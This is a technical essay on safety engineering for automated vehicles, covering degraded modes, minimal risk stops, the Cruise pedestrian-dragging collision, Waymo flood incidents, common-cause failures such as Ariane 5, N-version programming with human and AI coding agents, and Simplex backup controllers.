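*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of modes and monitors for parcel delivery vehicles, called a dependability cage. One monitor calculates a zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering, then counts the points inside that zone detected by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Too many points indicate an obstacle. The other monitor measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops in the dark or when leaves cover the lens.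 If either monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle makes an emergency stop and contacts an operator in a control centre.

The operator can then choose between modes. If a rubbish bin partly blocks the road, the operator can drive the vehicle remotely or switch it to limited autonomous driving, in which it keeps a smaller distance from obstacles and tries again to get past while the operator watches and can stop it. The vehicle may request a return to full autonomy, but only the operator can grant it. If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks the postman to wipe it and checks the picture before letting the vehicle continue.

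This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but the limited mode is an odd degraded mode because it relaxes a safety requirement and relies on a person watching a video feed to compensate. The vehicle also stops completely before anyone considers a milder response, so its automatic reaction is fail-safe rather than fail-degraded. Aniculaesei and colleagues want a later version to be able to switch directly to the limited mode and steer around the obstacle.

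The mode-switching logic is built so that a model checker, a program that searches every state a design can reach, can confirm that the vehicle is always in one of the defined modes. But the safety argument also requires negligible delays between the sensors, the vehicle and the control centre, a large assumption for a mobile network. A proof about the modes also doesn't show that the monitors raise the alarm in time.

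The tests addressed that only loosely. The team first used a one-eighth-scale model car on an indoor track, then drove a full-sized electric vehicle at 5 to 20 m/s towards a stationary object on a test track. After they adjusted the monitor's settings, it detected the object and requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". Read literally, that is too late to avoid a collision. Even with hard braking of 8 m/s² and no delay, a vehicle needs 1.6 metres to stop from 5 m/s and 25 metres from 20 m/s. The phrase may mean that the vehicle would have stopped with a metre to spare, but the article doesn't give stopping distances. In another test, the monitor detected a translucent bag over the camera.

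The evaluation was qualitative, so it shows that the modes can work as designed in a few chosen situations. It gives no false-alarm rate, which matters a lot because the design requires a person to deal with every alarm. If 1,000 vehicles each had a false alarm every two hours, and each alarm took three minutes to resolve, false alarms would occupy 25 operators full time.

### Remote driving only where the car can stop itself

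Depending on an operator creates a further problem if the connection fails. Brettin and colleagues consider an automated car that reaches roadworks it wasn't designed to handle. A remote driver takes over, using live video to steer and brake, but the connection drops halfway through. The automated driving system is still outside its operational design domain, so nothing in the specification defines what happens next. The car might brake as hard as it can and get hit from behind, or it might drive into a worker.

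One proposal would permit remote driving only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre (bringing itself to a stable stop) without a connection. A dedicated on-board system could do this. A lost connection then puts the car into a mode that the specification already defines. Other proposals select roads by measuring the mobile network, but a manufacturer doesn't control the phone masts and can't guarantee a signal.

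Brettin and colleagues argue for the proposal with an example and didn't test it in an experiment. In the example, an automated driving system can handle a motorway with an 80 km/h limit in dry weather. In rain, a remote driver can take over, because the car can still stop itself safely if the connection fails. Neither can handle snow, so the authorities might permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

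A car that can't drive through roadworks may not be able to stop safely in them either. Brettin and colleagues accept this, and conclude that a car that can't stop safely there must not be driven there remotely. A system that only has to stop has an easier job, since it has to find free space and avoid people but doesn't have to work out where the diverted lanes go. Still, they concede that it would count as a highly automated driving system. Their proposal makes remote driving safer, but it also removes much of its appeal, because companies often present remote driving as a way to avoid building such a system.

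### Waymo's flood restrictions

A company can also put a whole fleet into a degraded mode by shrinking the fleet's operational design domain. Colwell and colleagues, as summarised by Brettin and colleagues, call the smaller set of conditions a restricted operational domain. Their example is a car with a failed sensor, but the approach also works when a company finds a weakness in its software and has no fix yet.

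On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), and nobody was hurt. The Next Web attributes the incident to the lack of a "hard-stop condition" for water. In terms of the mode table, the car detected the trigger correctly but had the wrong response to it.

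The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It did this with weather-related controls and map changes, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

The restrictions failed a month later, on 20 May, when a storm hit Atlanta and an empty car got stuck in a flooded road and needed recovery. Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that "a handful" of others were temporarily delayed. Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute journey in a Waymo that got stuck three times. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge.

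Waymo said that the flooding started before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. Such alerts were only one of its inputs, but a restriction that depends on predicting floods will miss some. Waymo didn't answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather forecast can predict. The restrictions may well have kept cars out of other floods that didn't make the news as a result, but they clearly couldn't replace the ability to detect water and stop. Knudsen's account also suggests a different fault from the one in San Antonio, because a car that enters water at normal speed has probably not detected it.

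Waymo then used a blunter restriction, halting service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston after pausing it in San Antonio in late April (TTNews, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). A later AJC (2026) article on the return to service in Atlanta quotes Waymo as aiming to resume "as soon as it's safe and reliable". Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the return premature and wanted companies to demonstrate safe performance in bad weather first. She has a professional interest, but her condition is more useful for a specification than Waymo's because somebody outside the company could check whether Waymo had met it.

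Waymo's service returned more gradually in San Antonio. The cars drove there without customers for a few weeks before service resumed in September, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). By then Waymo had updated its weather alerts to react faster and its software to detect floodwater better.

In November, after its cars had repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, Waymo stopped using freeways altogether, which Rivers compares to the flood recall. This restriction has a more reliable trigger because the cars' maps show which roads are freeways, so it doesn't depend on predicting where the next closure will be. It also rules out every freeway trip, including those that would have gone without a problem.

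### The cost of degrading too readily

Stopping for water can cause trouble too. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, water spouting from manholes flooded two lanes of Oak Street. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still usable. The car in San Antonio should have stopped as this one did, but here stopping made a traffic jam worse. Several of the company's cars caused jams that day (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), and any of them could have held up an ambulance.

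Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited forecasts of severe rain and unusually high tides. Pausing early kept the cars from getting stranded, but it also left people without the service during Thanksgiving week. That was probably a good tradeoff, because the city was asking people to avoid nonessential travel.

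Pausing the service would be a bad degraded mode in ordinary drizzle. According to Rivers, Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right and holds in light rain, every unnecessary pause moves passengers into more dangerous cars. In a flood, human drivers can be the safer option. Knudsen finished her journey in an Uber with a human driver, who reached her in about 20 minutes.

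Engineers can make this trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that the water ahead is too deep, H the harm from driving into deep water, and C the harm from stopping unnecessarily. Stopping is better when

p > C / (H + C)

If driving in is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever p is above about 0.1 per cent. On a fast road with traffic close behind, an unnecessary stop might be 50 times worse than on a quiet street, which would raise the threshold to nearly 5 per cent. These harms are hard to estimate, but a team that picks a single threshold for every road is still making an unwritten judgement about them.

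The car can usually do something milder than stopping, such as slowing down. Slowing down has little downside, so the car can do it at a much lower probability of danger than stopping would require, and it gives the sensors more time to measure the water. The car in San Antonio did slow down, but its specification also needed to require it to stop before the water unless the sensors had shown by then that it could get through.

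## Choosing how and where the vehicle stops

When a car can no longer continue its trip, even in a degraded mode, it has to make a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop in a minimal risk condition. Despite these names, neither definition requires the risk to be as low as possible.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The terms come from J3016, in which the engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk need not be the lowest possible, and that J3016 explicitly does not address safety. A car stopped in a fast lane can meet this definition if driving on would have been riskier.

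At level 3 a person has to take over when the driving system reaches its limits, while at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Under J3016, that condition can vary with the type of failure, the operational design domain and the circumstances. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues on the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that this makes level 4 circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can still reach, any system that can stop always reaches one. A system that can only brake in its own lane, long the standard example of level 3, would therefore count as level 4.

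Smith proposes splitting the term into the *attainable* condition, which the damaged system can reach, and the *expected* condition, which a working driving system should reach given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, nobody could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. But if a deer destroys the sensors that the system needs to check its path to the shoulder, the attainable condition may be stopping in the lane, while the expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder. Smith would call that a failure of the driving system, though perhaps an acceptable one.

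Without this distinction, a manufacturer that leaves out a backup sensor also lowers the standard its car has to meet. Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator could belong to either.

Current rules don't settle how or where a vehicle should stop. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) review the European rules, which require a car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when its driving system can't continue. The standard ISO 23793 distinguishes stops in a lane from stops on the shoulder. In the United States, they write, manufacturers assess themselves voluntarily under federal guidance, although California also issues permits for driverless cars and can suspend those permits. They stress that a car can complete the required manoeuvre and still end up somewhere unacceptably dangerous.

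### A formal requirement for stopping

An engineer can state the requirement more exactly. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, a car has a state x, which includes its position and speed, and a mode σ, such as "normal" or "one sensor failed". Each mode has a safe set X_σ, which contains the states that the safety rules allow in that mode. Two more sets are needed for stopping. P contains the states in which the car may drive, and M_σ contains the acceptable stopped states. For every starting state x₀ in P, and every failure mode σ that the specification covers, the car must have a way of driving such that

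x₀, x₁, …, x_N all lie in X_σ, and x_N lies in M_σ, for some finite N

Wherever the car is when the fault occurs, it must be able to reach an acceptable stop in a finite number of steps, N, without passing through an unsafe state. This must hold for any behaviour of other traffic that the assumptions allow. A finite number of steps could still take an hour, so a usable specification also needs an upper limit on N.

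The condition restricts where a healthy car may drive. Suppose, as in the earlier mode table, that a robotaxi may continue at 10 m/s for two minutes after losing one brake circuit, which gives it 1,200 metres to find a stopping place. If the fault occurs near the start of a three-kilometre bridge with no shoulder, the car can't get off in time. The engineers can improve the backup brakes, accept stops in the lane on that bridge, or keep the cars off it. Kröger and Brettin suggest something like the last option. They say a car perhaps shouldn't drive where its stopping manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable place, even if its driving system can handle the road.

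The car also has to remain safe after it stops. Zheng and colleagues call a set of states "control-invariant" if a car can always stay inside it by choosing suitable commands. A car in a parking bay nearly meets this condition, but one stopped just beyond a bend doesn't, because an approaching lorry can create a danger while the car does nothing. The acceptable stopped states therefore need time limits too.

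### Lane, shoulder or a chosen place

Better stopping places usually demand more driving from a car that has just lost some of its ability to drive.

| Stopping place | What the car must still do | Main danger | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake | Another vehicle hits it, or it blocks an ambulance | The car can't steer or can't check the next lane |
| On the shoulder | Brake, steer and check for traffic | The car hits something on the way | The car can still drive safely for a short time |
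| A side street or car park | Drive and navigate for several minutes | The fault gets worse on the way | The fault is mild or develops slowly |

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used a similar scale. The scale appears in a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator as part of an investigation report. A car with a tolerable fault finished its trip and returned to its depot. A car with a more serious fault pulled over. If a car lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering out of places such as junctions. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

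In an example with invented figures, a car on a freeway loses some of its sensors, and help will take 20 minutes to arrive. If the car stops in its lane, the risk of a crash is 1 in 10,000 per minute. It could instead drive to the shoulder, with a risk of 5 in 10,000 per minute during the half-minute drive and 1 in 100,000 per minute while it waits there.

| Choice | Risk while driving | Risk while waiting | Total |
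|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | – | 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Go to the shoulder | 0.5 × 0.0005 = 0.00025 | 20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002 | 0.00045 |

Going to the shoulder carries less than a quarter of the risk, even though the car is five times as likely to crash in a minute of impaired driving as in a minute of standing in the lane. To find where the choice reverses, let r be the risk per minute of impaired driving:

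0.5r + 0.0002 = 0.002, so r = 0.0036

The car should stay in its lane if impaired driving is riskier than 36 in 10,000 per minute, about seven times the original figure. That limit corresponds to a risk of 18 in 10,000 for the whole trip to the shoulder.

The answer also depends on the wait. With the original figures, the two choices are equal when help takes about 2.8 minutes. If the car only needs a minute to restart a computer, it should stay where it is. (This assumes that every minute in the lane is equally dangerous. The first may well be the worst, because the drivers behind have had no warning.)

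The calculation also counts every crash as equally bad. If a crash during the wait does three times as much harm as one on the way to the shoulder, the choice reverses at an impaired-driving risk of 108 in 10,000 per minute instead of 36.

The case for staying in the lane is stronger on city streets, where Kröger and Brettin note that a stopped car is in less danger because the traffic around it is slower. Suppose the risk is 2 in 100,000 per minute in the lane and 1 in 100,000 at the kerb. Over 20 minutes, pulling over reduces the risk by only 1 in 5,000, so the manoeuvre is worthwhile only if its own risk is lower than that. Clearing the lane for other people might justify a little more risk, but not much more if there could be somebody under the car.

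### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 pm that day, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. Beyond the junction, a woman was crossing the road against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. This account comes from Koopman, who combined the investigators' timelines.

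| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan could collide, but it doesn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer |
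| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded state, and the car slows down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

After stopping once, a Cruise robotaxi moved again and dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping a second time. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

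Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, though it calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. The car's second movement was a separate failure, and Exponent acknowledged that an attentive driver would have stopped to investigate after the impact.

The car moved because its specified response depended on what it had hit, which side of the car had taken the impact, and how severe the impact was. Any object that wasn't a motor vehicle counted as a possible person, so the software's failure to classify the woman consistently didn't affect the response. But the software misjudged where she was and wrongly inferred an impact on the side of the car, which triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

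The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject that position, so the car kept moving to find a better one. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but the woman's body resisted its movement and one wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a fault in the car and stopped it, without recognising that somebody was underneath.

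Pulling over is a sensible rule for many side impacts. For example, if another car scrapes a robotaxi's door, the robotaxi should clear the lane. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the purpose of the manoeuvre as minimising safety risks and "other disruption". Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged this design, which is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence.

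The specification lacked a sufficient condition for moving again. Its rule assumed that the software had located the impact correctly and that nobody was under the car, and both assumptions were false. The software had recently tracked a pedestrian nearby and lost track of her, and the car had hit something that might have been a person. As with the police officer hidden by a bus, losing track of her was not evidence that she had gone.

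A better constraint would require the car, after hitting anything that may be a person, to stay still until somebody has confirmed that nobody is under it or touching it. Koopman similarly wants the position of every vulnerable road user to be unambiguous before a car moves, and argues that the Cruise car should have waited for remote assistance. Waiting would probably have worked, because remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was already pulling over. One of them described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and a camera on the left side showed her legs throughout.

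The constraint needs an exception for a fire or an approaching train, when staying still could be worse than moving. It also needs a default for a lost connection, normally to stay put. In the city-street example, the car should move only if the risk from moving is below 1 in 5,000, and a car that has just lost track of a person it may have hit cannot meet that limit.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that with its update, the car would have remained stationary. Its chief executive had reportedly called the collision an "edge case". The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Assuming each of the 950 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 35 million miles a year. They would then have three or four such collisions a year at the high end of Cruise's estimated rate, or one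 every three years at the low end.

### Stopped cars that block other people

A stationary car can cause harm without touching anyone. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) analyses public records of incidents in which automated vehicles stopped badly or failed to cooperate with people. Its table has 11 entries from 2022 to 2026. In seven, a stationary or suddenly stopping vehicle got in somebody's way, although one of these vehicles was a food delivery robot that blocked a fire engine.

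About ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several cars pulled over because of severe weather, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026 another car in Austin stopped near the scene of a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. The car obstructed an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it out of the way by hand.

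The other four entries are different. They include a car that drove away from police officers, cars that drove through emergency scenes, and the Cruise collision, where moving after the stop caused the additional harm. So the table doesn't support a general preference for moving over stopping. It also can't be used to calculate a rate, because some entries cover a single event and others cover repeated ones, and stops that bothered nobody are rarely reported in newspapers or raised at public hearings.

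Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars learn to recognise people with authority, follow their gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from remote staff. This would help in Austin if the car could still drive and an officer could wave it away. It would not help a car with broken steering, and remote guidance needs a working connection.

A traffic jam in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 exposed a different omission. Crowds had gathered to watch fireworks launched from the closed Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco (2026) reports in *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards. Popa (2026) writes in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic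 Jam* that some cars stopped in junctions full of pedestrians, and that clearing them took several hours. In its statement, Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and didn't mention batteries.

It isn't clear how many of the cars had begun a fallback and how many were simply queueing. Either way, battery charge belongs in the car's state, because a car that keeps its computers and sensors running while it waits is using up its ability to leave. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has to cover 4 km of a jam at 2 km/h to reach a parking place. Driving takes 0.25 kWh per kilometre, and the electronics and air conditioning draw 2 kW. The car needs

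4 × 0.25 + 2 × 2 = 5 kWh

Software that estimated the reserve from distance alone would set aside only 1 kWh. A specification should require the car to estimate how long its route out will take and to leave the road while it still has enough charge to do so.

Many people in the area lost mobile phone service that night. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once. If 30 assistants each needed five minutes per car, the last ten cars would wait 15 minutes before anyone started helping them. A minimal risk condition that depends on prompt help can therefore be acceptable when one car stops but not when a hundred do. The city had already seen this during its December 2025 power cut.

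### Leaving the stopped state

European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a person to be involved. In Germany, a remote operator reviews the manoeuvres the car proposes and can approve one. If the driving system can't move the car, Switzerland requires a driver at the scene to do it. Kröger and Brettin, who describe these rules, find almost nothing in them about a car whose fault remains.

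None of these rules would clearly have covered the Cruise collision. The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then set off again because its software was still directing it to an acceptable stopping place. A rule about leaving a minimal risk condition doesn't apply to a car that hasn't reached one yet. The restriction on moving has to apply to every stop after a collision, however the software classifies it.

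An operator dealing with a stranded car has three main choices, which are to leave it there, return it to traffic, or "limp" it to a better place with reduced capability. The answer depends on where the car is and why it stopped:

| Situation | Likely choice |
|---|---|
| The cause has gone and the car passes its checks | Return to traffic when there is a safe gap |
| The fault remains, but the car is in a good place | Stay and wait for a mechanic or tow truck |
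| The fault remains, the place is dangerous and the car can still drive a little | Limp to the nearest better place |
| The place is dangerous and moving is worse | Stay, warn other traffic and call for help |

Applying even the first row takes judgement. A car that stopped on a motorway shoulder because of heavy rain may pass every check once the rain ends, but to rejoin the traffic it must accelerate from a standstill beside vehicles at full speed. Kröger and Brettin accept that an operator may reasonably leave it there. Moving a car that has stood in a lane for some time can also surprise drivers who expect it to stay still.

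The earlier calculation applies here, but it should use only the remaining wait. If the tow truck is two minutes away, the car should stay in its lane, even if it has already been there for 18 minutes. Moving to the shoulder might have been right at the start, but the risk the car has already run shouldn't affect the decision now.

Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and traced what might follow from five of them, using yes-or-no questions in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. This shows that the sequences branch quickly, but not how often each branch occurs. Their ranking of the operator's options by risk is only illustrative. They expect operators to make mistakes, since the job combines long periods of little activity with sudden, complicated decisions. Sometimes both staying put and moving will carry an unacceptable risk,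 and an operator can't fix that. The specification has to prevent this by keeping the car off roads where it can happen.

### Whether stopping is worth the obstruction

The main argument for stopping is that a stationary car can't run anybody over, and most of the people stuck behind it lose only time. Tandon and colleagues concede that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash. The argument is strong for a car with failing brakes or no view of the road, but much weaker for one that has stopped because its software can't interpret some traffic cones.

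Suppose, again with invented figures, that one stop in 1,000 delays an ambulance on its way to a critically ill patient, and that the delay raises the patient's chance of dying by five percentage points. Each stop then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a death through obstruction. If driving on with failing brakes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, the car should stop. If driving slowly past the cones has a 1 in 200,000 chance, stopping is ten times as dangerous as continuing, even without counting the risk of a rear-end collision.

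The risk from obstruction also grows when several cars stop near each other. Drivers can usually get round one stranded robotaxi, but ten in the same few streets may block the detours as well. An argument based on one car's crash risk leaves this out, so a fleet operator needs a limit on how many of its cars can be stranded in one area.

A safer response to these problems is to require that police officers and firefighters be able to move a stopped car within, say, a minute, without waiting for a remote assistant, because they can look underneath it first. Requiring cars to clear the road quickly would be a poor response, since the Cruise car's movement was meant to do that.

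## Providing backups that do not fail with the main system

A car with a failing computer or brake can reach a safe stopping place only if something else can take over. Engineers fit backups for this, but a backup is useless if whatever disables the main system disables it too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components they had assumed were independent.

### What a shared cause does to the numbers

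Suppose a main channel and its backup each fail once in 10,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the channel has to work. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or once in 100 million demands. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as an overheated compartment. The probability of a joint failure is then about

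0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶

or once in 200,000 demands, which is 500 times as often. The other 95 per cent of failures hardly affect the result.

Adding a third channel with the same weakness barely improves reliability. If the three channels were independent, they would all fail together once in a trillion demands, but the hot compartment still disables all three once in 200,000. Moving one channel out of the compartment improves reliability far more.

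Engineers can rarely measure the shared fraction directly. By the earlier rule for fault-free testing, ruling out a joint failure rate above one in 100 million would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. So engineers have to look for shared causes one by one, such as a shared power supply, location, mechanic or program.

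Two identical pumps usually wear out at different times, so one can back up the other, but a design fault in a program disables every copy that receives the input that triggers it.

### Ariane 5 and its identical backup

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. It carried two guidance units, which measured its orientation and movement for the main computer. Both had the same hardware and ran the same software, largely unchanged from Ariane 4. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. The failure went as follows:

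1. A routine for aligning the units before launch kept running after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without a delay of 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 didn't need the routine, but its engineers kept it so that the software would stay the same.
2. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a value in the routine grew past 32,767, the largest number that its 16-bit format could hold.
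3. Converting the value to that format caused an exception, an error that interrupts a program's normal running.
4. The specification required a unit to report any exception, save the details and shut down its processor. The backup did this first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second.
5. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and steered the rocket off course.

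The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), they had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to reduce the processor's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units against that trajectory.

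The shutdown rule is sensible if a unit has a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy. The Inquiry Board blames the Ariane programme's culture of considering only such faults. It points out that the rule switched off two healthy units that could have kept sending their best estimates.

A backup written by another team to the same specification might have avoided the overflow, but only by luck, because the specification gave no reason to plan for Ariane 5's trajectory and required the unit to shut down after any exception. A backup that stopped the alignment routine at lift-off would have kept working, even if its programmers had not anticipated the overflow.

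### Do separately written programs fail separately?

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification. The programs all run at once, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. The method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. To be accepted, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs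 on a million more random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

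The effect on voting is easier to see in failures per million cases. The last row is calculated from the published failure counts.

| Arrangement | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Three programs voting, as observed | About 40 |
| Three programs voting, if independent | About 1 |

Voting therefore removed about 94 per cent of the failures, which is worthwhile. But an engineer who assumed that failures were independent would have predicted a failure rate about one-fortieth of the actual one.

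Many of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry or arithmetic. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, although an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of the same faults as other programs.

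Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance tests inadequate and the problem too small. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and said their own six-program study had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the six-program study did not test whether programs fail independently. It counted faults, and different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left little room for the programs to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs, developed by a method closer to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis of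 independent failure.

Knight and Leveson have the much stronger argument. Their critics were right that experiments with student programs of a few hundred lines can't establish what an industrial team would achieve. But that calls for more experiments and doesn't justify assuming in the meantime that the programs fail independently. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests, since Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless.

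AI has made extra versions cheap to produce, so researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from several companies. Of 69 programs in three languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected. Many made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, thin triangle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

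Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three programs voting. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Better testing might have removed that program with less effort.

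Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which used twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct solution from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30 per cent. Varying the model helped much more than varying the programming language or the prompt.

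Separately written programs are more useful for detecting errors when the system can respond safely to a disagreement between them. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, because the aircraft could land without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. These systems can catch an error even when both programs are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ.

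### A simple backup for a complicated controller

The Simplex arrangement, which dates from the 1990s, deliberately makes the backup less capable than the main controller. The main controller does the normal work and may be too complicated to verify. The backup can do little except keep the system safe, and engineers verify that it does so. They also verify the switch that decides which controller is in charge.

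*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) applies this to controllers based on machine learning and describes it as separating "capability" from "authority". The paper also stresses that the two controllers need not do the same job. This is the main difference from N-version programming, in which every program has to solve the whole problem and can fail on the same hard part.

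The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out the usual way to arrange this:

1. Engineers work out the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
2. They shrink this set by a margin, to allow for how much the system can change before the simple controller takes effect.
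3. While the system runs, the switch checks its state and the capable controller's proposed command at regular intervals.
4. If the state is inside the smaller set, the capable controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and its simple controller can only brake, at 4 m/s². From that speed it needs 50 metres to stop. But the switch checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. In those 0.3 seconds, a faulty main controller might accelerate at 2 m/s², which would take the car 6.1 metres closer and raise its speed to 20.6 m/s. The distance at which the switch has to act is therefore

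6.1 + 20.6² / (2 × 4) ≈ 59 metres

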